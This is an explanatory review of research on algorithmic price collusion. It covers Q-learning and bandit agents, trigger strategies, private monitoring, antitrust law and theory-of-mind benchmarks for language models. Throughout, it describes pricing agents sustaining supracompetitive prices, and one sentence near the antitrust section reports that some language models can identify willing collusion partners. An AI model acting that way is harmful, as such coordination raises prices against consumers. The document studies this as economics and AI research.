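The recovery is also weak evidence of a punishment scheme. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible situations eventually led to the same prices or cycle of prices, so the agents would have returned there after any disturbance. Even pairs with random numbers in their tables returned to their previous prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs. However, agents using a punishment scheme designed to forgive would also return from every situation. It matters more whether the path back makes every kind of deviation unprofitable.

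Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that it does not. The single forced price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, in line with the original result. They then calculated each agent's best plan against its partner's fixed strategy, allowing for repeated deviations. These plans would have raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average. Both agents were already playing a best response in only one pair, whereas Calvano and colleagues had reported this for about half of their sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only one-step changes, after which the agent returns to its learned strategy. A firm can lose from every one-step change on its usual path and still gain from a longer plan.

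Differences in training explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained agents until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. They did this for only five pairs, so the size of the remaining gain is uncertain.

The researchers also matched each trained agent with a program that played grim trigger and started out cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut it and caused a permanent price war, which they had no working model of the opponent to predict. The agents may still have punished their original partners, because a table trained against one rival can contain useless values for situations that only another rival would create. The table was large enough for a working grim trigger, which the researchers could write into the same 225 rows.

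The forced cut therefore shows that these agents deter the simplest kind of undercutting, but not that they have learned a general rule for enforcing an agreement. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, prices stay high mainly because the agents stop experimenting before they find profitable deviations.

### High prices with nothing to enforce them

This explanation fits a distinction economists make between genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high price, and spurious collusion, in which firms have not discovered that undercutting is profitable.

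Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that Q-learning can produce spurious collusion. Suppose every entry in the firms' Q-tables starts at zero and, by chance, all firms choose the same high price throughout the experimental phase. That price then has a positive value while every other price is still at zero, so the firms keep charging it once they stop experimenting. The same argument works for the competitive price, and which price the firms get stuck on depends on chance. The proof relies on a single, very unlikely sequence of choices, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is common.

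Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the learned table amounts to grim trigger, which is an equilibrium if the firms are patient enough. They report a related proof by Bertrand and colleagues (2025) that a Q-learning agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against itself learns win-stay-lose-shift under certain conditions, including optimistic starting values. This is the cooperative strategy that did well in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations. Q-learning can thus produce real punishment or none, and an observer cannot tell which from prices alone.

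Agents can reach high prices even without observing a rival's actions or modelling the rival. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) have two bandit algorithms play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each algorithm records only its own actions and payoffs, and compares its average payoff from high-price rounds with its average from low-price rounds.

The comparison depends on how often the agents happen to choose the same price. Let *H* be the share of an agent's high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and *L* the share of its low-price rounds in which the rival also charged the low price. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

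```
average from the high price = 3H
average from the low price  = 5(1 − L) + L = 5 − 4L
the high price looks better if 3H + 4L > 5
```

If both agents choose by separate coin flips, *H* and *L* are both one half, the left side is 3.5, and the low price looks better. If their prices always happen to match, the left side is 7. Each agent then earns 3 from high prices and 1 from low prices, so it learns to charge the high price. It never observes what undercutting would earn, because the other agent always changes its price at the same moment.

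Douglas and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how the agents experiment:

| How both agents experiment | Price they learn to prefer |
|---|---|
| They choose at random a fixed share of the time, forever | Always the low price |
| They choose at random for a set period, then commit to the better-looking price | Either, but the chance of the high price shrinks exponentially with the length of that period |
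| They choose at random less and less often | Either, depending on payoffs and luck |
| They use the same rule with no randomness | Always the high price |
| They use a non-random rule with different settings | The high price in 41.3% of 73,000 simulated games |
| They use the same non-random rule, but one starts up to 99 rounds earlier | The high price in 37.7% of 71,000 simulated games |

The simulations in the last two rows used the upper confidence bound rule, which favours actions that have given high rewards or that the agent has rarely tried. Two identical copies with the same history always make the same choice. In a more realistic market with 100 prices, the copies learned to charge the maximum when sales were predictable. Random noise in sales led to lower prices, presumably because it gave the two copies different histories.

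Agents that gradually experiment less are likely to settle on the high price if the payoff when both charge the low price is less than about a quarter of the payoff when both charge the high price. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, that ratio is a third, so these agents would probably learn to compete.

These results weaken the case for banning pricing algorithms from reacting to competitors' prices. Such a ban would stop trigger strategies, but it wouldn't affect the bandit algorithms in these simulations, which already don't react to competitors' prices. Two firms that buy the same software might end up with high prices just because their programs experiment in the same way.

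### When firms model a rival's response

In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, Cho and Williams (2024) give each firm two explicit models of how its rival sets prices. In the first, the rival charges a constant price whatever the firm does. In the second, the rival's price is a linear function of the firm's own price. The firm estimates both models from past prices, weights each by how well it fits, and sets its own price accordingly. The firms care only about current profit, so the threat of later punishment can't influence them.

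Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, where *p* is its own price and *r* is its rival's. If each treats the other's price as fixed, they settle on a price of 4 and earn 32 each. If each expects the other to match half of any price increase, they settle on 4.8. If each expects the other to match its price exactly, both charge 6, the price a cartel would choose, and earn 36 each.

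Prices in the model usually stay near the competitive level, with small independent shocks to each firm. Occasionally, the shocks push both prices in the same direction for a while. Each firm then estimates that its rival follows its price changes, so it raises its price. Both firms do this at the same time, so the new data appear to confirm their estimates, and prices climb quickly to near the cartel level. The feedback stops there, and independent shocks eventually bring prices back down.

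This happens repeatedly, and the firms come to rely entirely on the linear model. If they could use only the constant-price model, prices would not keep climbing again. The rises and falls in price look like a cartel interrupted by price wars, even though no firm ever punishes another.

These firms' zero-order models of each other are false, because neither firm actually reacts to the other's current price. Both earn more on average because they make the same mistake. A more accurate model of the rival would reduce their profits, whereas in the earlier games better predictions usually helped the agent that made them.

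Whether any of this is collusion depends on the definition. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts Harrington's definition, which requires a scheme of rewards and punishments, with the view of Abada and colleagues that high prices harm consumers however they arise. The bandits and the linear modellers coordinate only in that their prices move together. The difference still matters in practice, because a firm that discovers it can profit by undercutting will probably do so unless something deters it.

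### New partners and hidden prices

An agent that has learned to collude by responding to its partner's prices can't easily collude with a new partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with partners from other sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. As the agents continued to learn, it recovered to nearly its original level in less than a tenth of the original learning time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched learning off, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

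This matters for real markets, where partners change. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) points out that Q-learning learns too slowly for a live market, and assumes firms would train it beforehand against itself. It expects this to produce strategies that work against many opponents, but the trained agents in these two experiments did not transfer well. Dorner also doubts that collusion in simple simulated markets would carry over to real ones. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* says there is no evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing.

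An agent that could attribute goals to a new partner might guess that the partner also prefers high prices and look for a way to signal cooperation. De Weerd and colleagues' first-order agents gained a similar advantage on unfamiliar boards. But it may be simpler to give agents less information about their rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Eschenbaum and colleagues made collusion more robust to new partners by letting each agent see only its own last price.

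A Q-learning agent that responds only to prices cannot tell why a rival has cut its price. If the rival's costs have fallen and only the rival knows this, the agent sees the same pair of prices as it would if the rival were trying to steal its customers, so it uses the same row of its table and responds in the same way. Calvano and colleagues left out lasting shocks of this kind, and they warn that collusion could be harder to sustain when price cuts are difficult to interpret. If firms had to publish their costs, a larger table that included them could distinguish the two cases. Otherwise, the agent has to consider what its rival knows.

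All the trigger strategies described here also depend on seeing the rival's price. Calvano and colleagues consider this reasonable for many online marketplaces, since Amazon, for example, lets sellers look up one another's current and past prices. But firms that negotiate privately with customers can offer secret discounts. A bandit may still arrive at a high price in such a market, because it never used the rival's price, but it can't punish a discount it doesn't see. A seller that wants to punish secret discounts has to infer them from its own sales, and low sales could also mean weak demand. If it retaliates against a rival that didn't discount, the rival may mistake the retaliation for a new deviation. The seller therefore needs to estimate what the rival has noticed, which is the central difficulty of collusion under private monitoring.

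## When must colluding agents track what their partners know?

In *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964), George Stigler explained that a seller can't tell a rival's secret discounts apart from weak demand. Economists call this private monitoring, where agents interact repeatedly and each sees only its own noisy signal of what the others did. An agent using a trigger strategy then has to react to a signal that its partner may know nothing about.

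### An alarm that only one seller hears

In the trigger-strategy example, two sellers earn 3 points each when both charge the high price, 1 each when both charge the low price, and 5 and 0 when one undercuts the other. Here those payoffs are averages over good and bad luck, so a seller can't infer its partner's price from its earnings. It gets only an alarm, such as a bad week of sales, which follows 90% of the partner's low prices and 10% of its high ones. The two sellers' alarms are independent. Each seller plays grim trigger, charging the high price until its own first alarm and the low price forever after. The discount factor is 0.9.

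Suppose seller A gets an alarm after the first round. Grim trigger starts with the high price, so A knows that its partner B charged it and that the alarm is false. There is a 90% chance that B had no alarm and will charge the high price again. A's plans are worth the following totals from the second round on:

| A's plan | If B had no alarm (90%) | If B had an alarm (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
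| Charge the low price from now on, as grim trigger requires | 14.4 | 10 | 14.0 |
| Charge the high price once more, then the low price | 15.6 | 9 | 14.9 |

A does better by not punishing yet. It also has no reason to let the alarm affect any later round, because A can't learn anything from it about what B did or saw. B would treat its own alarm the same way. But if neither seller reacts to a first-round alarm, undercutting in that round earns 2 extra points and goes unpunished, so the agreement breaks down.

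A needs only a first-order model to ignore the alarm, because it just has to infer that B probably still thinks nothing is wrong. But seeing that it could undercut safely requires a second-order model, because A has to predict what an alarm would lead B to believe about what A has seen.

Two programs that followed grim trigger blindly would each earn 18.4 points over the whole game, compared with 10 if they competed throughout and 30 if they colluded without false alarms. Reasoning about the partner's knowledge can therefore destroy an agreement that such programs would keep for a while. A program that learns from experience might abandon it too, since ignoring the first alarm earns more points on average.

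The agreement survives if both sellers usually get false alarms at the same time, for example because a slump hits the whole market. Suppose each seller still gets a false alarm 10% of the time, but its partner gets one too in 95% of those cases. After an alarm, A still knows that B didn't cheat, but it punishes B by cutting its price because it expects B to do the same. Charging the low price from then on is worth 10.2 points to A, and no plan that starts with the high price is worth more than 9.6.

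*Coordination failure in repeated games* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) studies signals that are almost public. It finds that agents can keep coordinating if their rules use only a fixed number of recent signals, since they have probably all seen the same ones. Under grim trigger, a single bad signal starts permanent punishment, so if only one partner sees it, the two can lose coordination permanently.

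Sellers with independent alarms can also make an alarm informative by choosing their strategies at random. In a scheme Sekiguchi proposed in 1997, each seller secretly makes this choice before the first round, between grim trigger and always charging the low price. If the two strategies are equally likely, a first-round alarm means there is a 90% chance that the partner chose the low price. But some agreements then fail from the start, and each seller has to keep estimating what the other has seen.

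People seem to notice when their private signals are correlated, but they don't benefit much from it. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) had subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with private signals. When the signals were correlated, a substantial number of subjects adopted strategies that took the correlation into account. Subjects with correlated signals still cooperated no more than those with independent signals, who were more lenient. *Collusion with secret price cuts* found less collusion in experiments with imperfect information, as Stigler's argument predicts, but players seemed to settle on the one-shot competitive outcome instead of using trigger strategies.

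### Reporting what each seller saw

If sellers can talk, each can publicly report its private signals, and all of them can base their next prices on the reports. Kandori and Matsushima (1998) and Compte (1998) proved folk theorems for this case. A folk theorem is, roughly, a result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible division of payoffs that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. Obara's *Folk Theorem with Communication* (2005) extended Compte's technique to correlated signals.

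Reports help only if the sellers have no reason to lie. The usual solution is to let a seller's report affect the other sellers' later earnings but not that seller's own. A seller then earns the same whether it reports an alarm or hides it.

Awaya and Krishna (2016), in *On Communication and Collusion*, found a subtler use for sales reports, which can expose a firm that secretly undercuts its rival. Suppose that when two firms charge the same price, their sales are both strong or both weak in 95% of months. A firm that secretly undercuts sells well every month, so it can no longer infer its rival's sales from its own. Because it has lost track of what its rival knows, its report matches the rival's only half the time if strong and weak months are equally common, and the frequent mismatches expose it. They give conditions under which firms that exchange these unverifiable reports collude almost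 perfectly, while firms that can't communicate fall well short.

Real cartels have exchanged sales figures. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* describes an equilibrium in which firms truthfully report their sales and then pay one another based on the reports. Its properties fit the agreements in the citric acid, lysine and vitamins cartels well. Members of such a cartel don't need a deep model of one another's beliefs, because they can rely on the reported sales. But they need a channel for sending the reports, which can become evidence.

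### Making the partner's knowledge irrelevant

The sellers can also make each other's private signals irrelevant by choosing strategies that each remain optimal whatever signals the other seller has seen. *Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2005) calls this a belief-free equilibrium.

In the market with independent alarms, A could use this rule:

| A's last price | A's last signal | Chance that A charges the high price next |
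|---|---|---|
| High | No alarm | 100% |
| High | Alarm | 83% |
| Low | No alarm | 8.5% |
| Low | Alarm | 0% |

Under this rule, B's future is worth 27.5 points when A is about to charge the high price and 11.25 when A is about to charge the low one. Suppose A is charging the high price. Undercutting earns B 2 extra points now and raises the chance of an alarm from 10% to 90%. An alarm makes A switch to the low price 17% of the time, and a switch costs B 16.25 points, starting next round:

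```
0.8 × 0.171 × 16.25 × 0.9 = 2.0
```

The gain and the loss cancel. They also cancel when A is charging the low price, where B gains 1 point by undercutting and loses 1 point in expectation. B therefore does equally well with either price at any time, and would gain nothing from knowing everything A had seen. If B uses the same rule and both start high, each averages 2.75 points a round, and neither can gain by changing its strategy.

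Press and Dyson's rule for fixing an opponent's score also depends only on the previous round and leaves the opponent indifferent between its actions. Under either rule, the players don't have to track each other's private histories, though each still relies on the other to follow its rule.

These strategies also handle some changes of partner better than Calvano and colleagues' pricing agents did. Ely and colleagues prove that a player can take its strategy from one belief-free equilibrium into another if both equilibria leave the players indifferent among the same actions in each round.

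Belief-free strategies support many outcomes, but in most games other than the prisoner's dilemma they can't support every outcome covered by a folk theorem, even when errors become very rare. As errors vanish, a player can earn no more than its lowest payoff among the actions it is indifferent between, with the partner acting as favourably as the equilibrium allows. In the sellers' game this limit still allows the collusive payoff of 3, because B gets 3 by matching a high price and 5 by undercutting it. Players lose more in games where one of the actions they are indifferent between gives a low payoff even against a cooperative partner.

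Ignoring what the partner knows can also waste useful information. Kandori (2006), in *Chicken in Prison*, defines a weaker version of belief-free equilibrium, in which a player needs a belief about the partner's latest signal but not about its earlier history. He gives an example where this version does better than any belief-free equilibrium.

Indifference also makes the arrangement fragile. B's identical rule gives A the same total whether A punishes 17% of alarms or none, so A has no reason to prefer 17%. Heller's *Instability of belief-free equilibria* shows that essentially none of these equilibria is evolutionarily stable. Small changes in how potential opponents behave can upset them. Programs with fixed rules could collude this way, but programs that keep learning may gradually stop doing so.

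### Agreeing on when to start

All these schemes assume that the sellers have already begun to collude. Starting is harder, because a seller that raises its price alone loses customers. Each seller therefore wants to know that the other will raise its price too.

Computer scientists study this as the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together and lose if one attacks alone. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that no exchange of messages can guarantee a joint attack.

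The proof starts with a plan that never lets one general attack alone, and with the smallest number of delivered messages after which both attack. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks even if it didn't. Since the plan never lets him attack alone, the other general must also attack without that message, so one message fewer would have been enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, so the generals would have to attack without any communication. A joint attack that cannot fail requires common knowledge, which unreliable messengers cannot create.

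A seller can risk raising its price without a guarantee that its partner will too, as long as the odds are good. But Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that even a long exchange of messages can leave the odds too low. Suppose two sellers earn 2 points each if they both raise prices when demand is strong. A seller loses 3 points if it raises its price alone or when demand is weak. Strong and weak demand are equally likely, and only the first seller knows which it is. When demand is strong, the first seller's computer automatically notifies the second's, which confirms receipt, and the computers keep confirming each other's confirmations until a message gets lost. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost.

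A second seller that has received nothing is 91% sure that demand is weak, so it doesn't raise its price. If the first seller has sent one message and received no reply, either its message got lost, with probability 0.1, or the reply did, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It is therefore 53% likely that the second seller received nothing and won't raise its price, so the first seller won't either. The same calculation applies after every further confirmation. Even after ten confirmations, neither seller raises its price, although both know that demand is strong.

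Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that people would behave this way. Two sellers that think only two or three steps ahead might treat ten confirmations as certainty, raise their prices and profit.

The confirmations cause the trouble. If the first seller sends one message and the computers send no confirmations, the first seller is 90% sure that the second knows about the demand. Raising is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 points to the first seller, provided the second raises whenever it gets the message. If the second seller gets the message, it knows that the first will raise.

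The concept of common *p*-belief, which Monderer and Samet introduced in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), explains the difference. A fact is common *p*-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does, and so on. In this market, a seller should raise its price if it is at least 60% sure that its partner will. When the single message arrives, strong demand is common 0.9-belief, which is enough. With automatic confirmations, a seller is never more than 47% sure that its partner got the latest message, so one of the beliefs in this sequence always falls below 60%.

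The alarms in the first example differ in the same way. A seller with an independent alarm thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner has one too, while a seller with a correlated alarm puts the chance at 95%. In both problems, if the same event usually informs both sellers, they can act together without certainty.

### Sharing only part of a plan

Firms that avoid explicit talks may agree on much less than a complete plan. Harrington (2017), in *A theory of collusion with partial mutual understanding*, examines how much they have to agree on. In his model, each firm sees all past prices but doesn't know the others' strategies. The firms have common knowledge that they are rational, that each will at least match a price increase up to some limit, and that any failure to match will bring competitive prices from then on. They have no shared understanding of who will lead a price increase,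 when, or by how much.

In Cho and Williams's kind of market, where a firm charging *p* against a rival charging *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, the competitive price is 4 and the cartel price is 6. With a discount factor of 0.6, grim trigger can sustain the cartel price, but Harrington's firms will not price above 5, apart from a possible rounding step.

A leader loses sales until its rival matches its price. At a price of 5, the leader loses 3 points now per unit of a small price increase, then gains 2 points per unit in each round after the rival matches. All the later rounds together are worth 1.5 times one round today, so the loss and the gain are equal at 5. At any higher price, the leader would lose more than it gained. With a complete agreement, both firms would move to 6 together and neither would have to lead.

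A firm might still lead beyond 5 if it expected its rival to take the next step. But no firm will lead all the way to 6, because its rival would only match. Both firms know this, so neither will lead to the price just below 6 either, and so on down to 5. If prices move in tenths, this argument takes about ten steps, and each step requires another layer of belief about the other firm's reasoning. A firm with a second-order model could follow only the first few steps and might lead further than a perfect reasoner would, so here too deeper reasoning about the partner can reduce collusion.

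The shared beliefs limit how high prices can go, but they are also consistent with competitive prices, since each firm may wait for the other to lead. Harrington then adds assumptions about what firms initially expect of each other and how they learn from play. Under these assumptions, firms eventually reach supracompetitive prices without ever having common knowledge of the plan. They learn much of what they didn't know at the start by watching prices.

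Evidence from petrol stations suggests that leading a price increase is expensive. Harrington cites research on Quebec City, where a station charging more than 2 cents above the city's lowest price lost 35–50% of its daily volume. In Perth, Shell led price increases over 85% of the time until a new law required stations to set each day's prices in advance, so rivals could not match an increase until the next day. The three largest firms then shared the lead much more evenly.

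US airlines avoided the cost by announcing fare increases for a future date. If the other airlines announced the same increase, they all raised fares on the same day. Otherwise, the first airline withdrew its increase. A settlement with the US Department of Justice later banned most such announcements for ten years.

### Inventing a signal

Partners that can't talk openly may also have to invent a way to communicate. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated this with two agents on a three-by-three grid. The Sender knows where both agents' tokens have to finish, while the Receiver knows neither position. The Sender moves his token first, and his path is the only message he can send. The Receiver then moves hers. Afterwards, they learn only whether both tokens ended up in the right place.

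Two zero-order agents can easily learn conflicting meanings for the same path. Suppose the Sender moves right, up, left and left, and the Receiver wrongly goes to the tile on the right. He learns to use that path when he wants her to go to that tile, while she learns to go somewhere else when she sees it. A first-order Receiver can fix this by working out where he now expects her to go. But if the Sender is also a first-order agent, he expects her to avoid the tile, and they misunderstand each other again.

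The researchers counted failures until a pair had succeeded with all 56 combinations of goals, and averaged the counts over many simulated games. In one version, Senders preferred short paths. In the other, they preferred short paths that crossed the Receiver's goal, as people tend to do.

| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Failures with short paths | Failures with paths through her goal |
|---|---|---|---|
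| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 2 | 0 | 258 | 249 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 290 | 109 |
| 1 | 2 | 108 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

With short paths, a zero-order Sender and a first-order Receiver did best, and raising either agent's order made the pair do worse. Second-order modelling helped most in the other version. Suppose the Receiver's goal is the top right corner and the Sender's is the top left. If the Sender moved right first, the Receiver would be unsure whether the message meant the corner or the tile below it. A second-order Sender predicts this confusion and moves up first, which leaves only one interpretation. The second-order Sender never failed with a Receiver that modelled it, even when both the goal and the message were new.

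This success depends on a preference that the researchers built into every agent, so each agent could rely on its partner to share it. This shared preference resembles the partial understanding in Harrington's model. The game also gives the agents no incentive to cheat. De Weerd and colleagues expect theory of mind to help partners settle on a convention, but they think it is unlikely to help maintain one that both want to keep.

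Would-be colluders may first have to find each other. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Else Is In?* that some language models can identify a willing partner.

### What the law requires firms to know

Antitrust law also distinguishes high prices from the beliefs behind them. US courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", and European courts look for a "concurrence of wills". *Exploring the Boundaries of Unlawful Collusion* explains that Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, prohibits the mutual understanding that produces high prices, not the high prices themselves.

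This makes the earlier pricing programs hard to classify. Two bandit algorithms can reach a high price without observing or modelling each other, so a court would find little evidence of mutual understanding in their behaviour alone. The firms that chose the programs may still have such an understanding, for example if each knows that the other uses the same software and expects it to keep prices high.

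Courts can't observe beliefs, so they infer them from messages and conduct. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), one firm sent the others a letter proposing coordinated prices and made clear that all of them were receiving it. Each recipient could tell that the others had the proposal, and that the others knew the recipient had it too. The firms coordinated without exchanging assurances.

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar message in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared online booking system. The administrator used the system to send them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

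The court held that sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency knew about it. But sending it, together with other consistent evidence, could justify presuming that the agency knew, unless the agency showed, for example, that it had never opened the message. An agency that knew of the message and didn't object could be presumed to have joined the coordination. It could rebut that presumption by showing that it had publicly distanced itself, reported the matter to the authorities or consistently given discounts above the cap.

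## Do language models pass tests of second-order belief?

Language models correctly answer many questions about what one character in a short story believes about another's beliefs, but a correct answer often takes less reasoning than the wording suggests. Researchers adapted these questions from the ones psychologists ask people.

### The ice-cream van and the chocolate

Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer devised the original second-order false-belief test in 1985. *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* (Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya, 2015) gives a short version. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park and then split up. Later, each of them hears that the van has gone to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. The child has to say where John thinks that Mary thinks the van is.

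The correct answer is the park. John knows the van has moved, but he has no reason to think Mary knows, so he expects her to believe it is still where they saw it. Children typically pass this kind of test between the ages of five and seven. Experimenters also check that a child has followed the story. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, for example, put the second-order question only to children who had passed questions about memory and reality.

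A child who answers "the church" is wrong, but might be reporting either where the van is or where Mary thinks it is. Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, used stories with a third location to tell these errors apart. In one, Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves. His sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. Murat sees this through the window, but Ayla doesn't notice him. While both are away, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The child is then asked where Ayla thinks Murat will look for it.

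- "In the drawer" is correct and takes a second-order model.
- "In the toy box" is where Murat will really look, so it is a first-order answer.
- "On the TV stand" is where the chocolate is, so it is a zero-order answer.

Only 17% of the answers from 72 children aged five and six were correct. Of the wrong answers, 65% were first-order and 29% zero-order. Most of these children could thus take a character's belief into account, but not another character's belief about that belief. Earlier studies disagreed about how common zero-order answers are. One found none, while another reported 60% in preliminary results.

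### Language models take the test

Kosinski gave language models theory-of-mind tests designed for people, as did Strachan and co-authors. Street and co-authors tested higher orders of theory of mind and concluded that the models performed as well as adults. Wu and co-authors built Hi-ToM (2023), a benchmark with up to four nested beliefs per question.

Ullman objected in 2023 that models fail when someone makes trivial alterations to the stories. If Maxi's cupboards had glass doors, for example, he could see the chocolate, and the familiar answer would be wrong. *FANToM* (2023), a benchmark based on conversations, cites this lack of robustness but adds that worked examples and step-by-step prompting can improve performance.

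*Beyond Belief Nesting* points out that a question can name four layers of belief even when those layers never differ in the story. Using only new stories would not fix this problem.

### Four names, one event

In the paper's example, the question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as someone moved the cake for the last time, each knows that the others saw it. The answer is then the cake's actual location, which a reader can give while ignoring all four names.

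The same question becomes much harder if the characters leave one at a time:

| What happens | Who watches together | Layer that this event settles |
|---|---|---|
| The cake goes into the fridge | Amy, Ben, Carol, Dan | What Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks |
| Dan leaves, and the cake goes into the oven | Amy, Ben, Carol | What Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks |
| Carol leaves, and the cake goes into the cupboard | Amy, Ben | What Amy thinks Ben thinks |
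| Ben leaves, and the cake goes into a tin | Amy | What Amy thinks |

The answer is now the fridge, and each layer has its own event. The effective order counts these events:

```
layer j         = the chain made of the first j names in the question
settling event  = the latest event that fixes what that chain believes
effective order = number of different settling events across all layers
```

An event determines the first layer if it changed that character's own belief. It determines a longer chain if the first character had access to it and believed the next character did too, and so on along the chain. The four-name question has an effective order of 1 in the first story and 4 in the second. The ice-cream question has the full order of 2, because John learns where the van is from one event and a different event determines what he thinks Mary believes.

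The two kinds of auction differed in effective order. When an appraisal is published, that single event determines what A believes, what B believes and what each thinks the other believes. If A has read the appraisal privately and B may have seen her leaving the office, those beliefs depend on different events.

The researchers applied this count to three existing benchmarks, at the highest level of each:

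| Benchmark | Questions | Nested beliefs in the wording | Average effective order | Questions that need every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 1,998 | 2 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 3,298 | 2 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 120 | 4 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Just over half of the lost layers in Hi-ToM are lost because an extra character saw the same event as the others. Another third are lost because characters come and go while nothing happens to the object. In the rest, a single statement in the story reveals several layers at once.

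Many questions also have the same answer as a simpler question. In 85% of Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the right answer matches either the object's real location or the answer to a question about a shorter chain of beliefs. A model could therefore score well by tracking only the object and one or two characters.

The test by Street and co-authors has a similar problem, and it also counts orders differently. Hayashi notes that Perner and Wimmer count only the mental states a respondent attributes. Street and co-authors also count the respondent and every mental-state verb, even those in parallel clauses. Their sixth-level statements nest three or four states by the count used in the earlier sections. Their average effective order is 2.00, but this figure is less certain than those in the table because a language model identified the settling events.

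High scores don't rule out shortcuts, though this isn't proof that the models used them. People use shortcuts too. In 2023, Wilson and co-authors found that human performance on deeply nested questions dropped sharply when following only part of the chain no longer gave the right answer.

### A test that needs every layer

The researchers then built their own benchmark, HopToM, deciding who sees what before writing any story. They started with ten structures, wrote ten variants of each, and told each variant both as a narrative and as a dialogue. That gave 200 texts, each with one question at every order from first to fifth. Answering any of these 1,000 "certified" questions requires reasoning through every layer of belief named in its wording. Another 800 control questions can be answered with shortcuts.

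In September 2026, four recent models answered without extended thinking. Twenty people also answered questions about three of the stories. The table shows the percentage of certified questions each got right:

| Respondent | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
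| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the four models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The second-order results matter most for bidding and bargaining, where reasoning beyond second order rarely helped. GPT-6 Sol answered 62.0% of the second-order questions correctly, and the other three models answered fewer than half correctly. At fourth order, those three did no better than guessing. The multiple-choice version of the test offers six places from each story, so guessing would be right 17% of the time.

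The models had the full text of the stories available, while the people could not reread them. The human scores therefore partly measure memory, so the comparison doesn't show that models understand beliefs better than people do. Adults scored only 31.7% on second-order questions, although seven-year-olds usually pass the ice-cream question, which is also second-order. The stories must be hard for reasons other than nested beliefs, such as the number of events to keep track of. This applies to the models too, since three of them missed over a quarter of the first-order questions.

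Order only partly explains the scores. The models did about equally well at second and third order, and the people did much better at third than at second. The 200 questions at each order are rewordings of ten puzzles, so one unusually hard puzzle can shift every score at that order. Two of the models' scores rose slightly at fifth order, perhaps because the deepest layer of the certified questions depends on one of the earliest events, as in the cake story. A model that names an early location therefore has a good chance of being right.

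Shortcuts clearly helped the people, who got 76.7% of the second-order controls right, but they helped the four models less. In a rough comparison across orders two to five, each model scored between 4 and 11 points higher on the controls than on the certified questions. Shortcuts helped two smaller models with public weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, much more. On certified questions above first order, these two models got 64% and 56% right when a simpler question happened to have the same answer, and 10% when none did.

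The format of the test can matter more than the order of belief. When given a list of options, Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 34.0% to 92.4% on the narratives, while GPT-6 Sol barely changed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got worse. A model can use the list to answer by elimination, but to reach 92.4% that way it must rule out five other places that the story mentions. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore probably tracks beliefs much better than its open-ended answers suggest. Extended thinking also helped, raising the four models' average to 60.5% at fourth order. A score of 20% therefore measures quick, unaided answers rather than the most these models can do.

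### Answers from too short a chain

At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen3's were correct answers to a shorter chain of beliefs, such as what Amy thinks Ben thinks. At second order, most wrong answers gave the last-named character's own belief. The children who answered "in the toy box" made this kind of mistake by saying where Murat would look instead of where Ayla thought he would.

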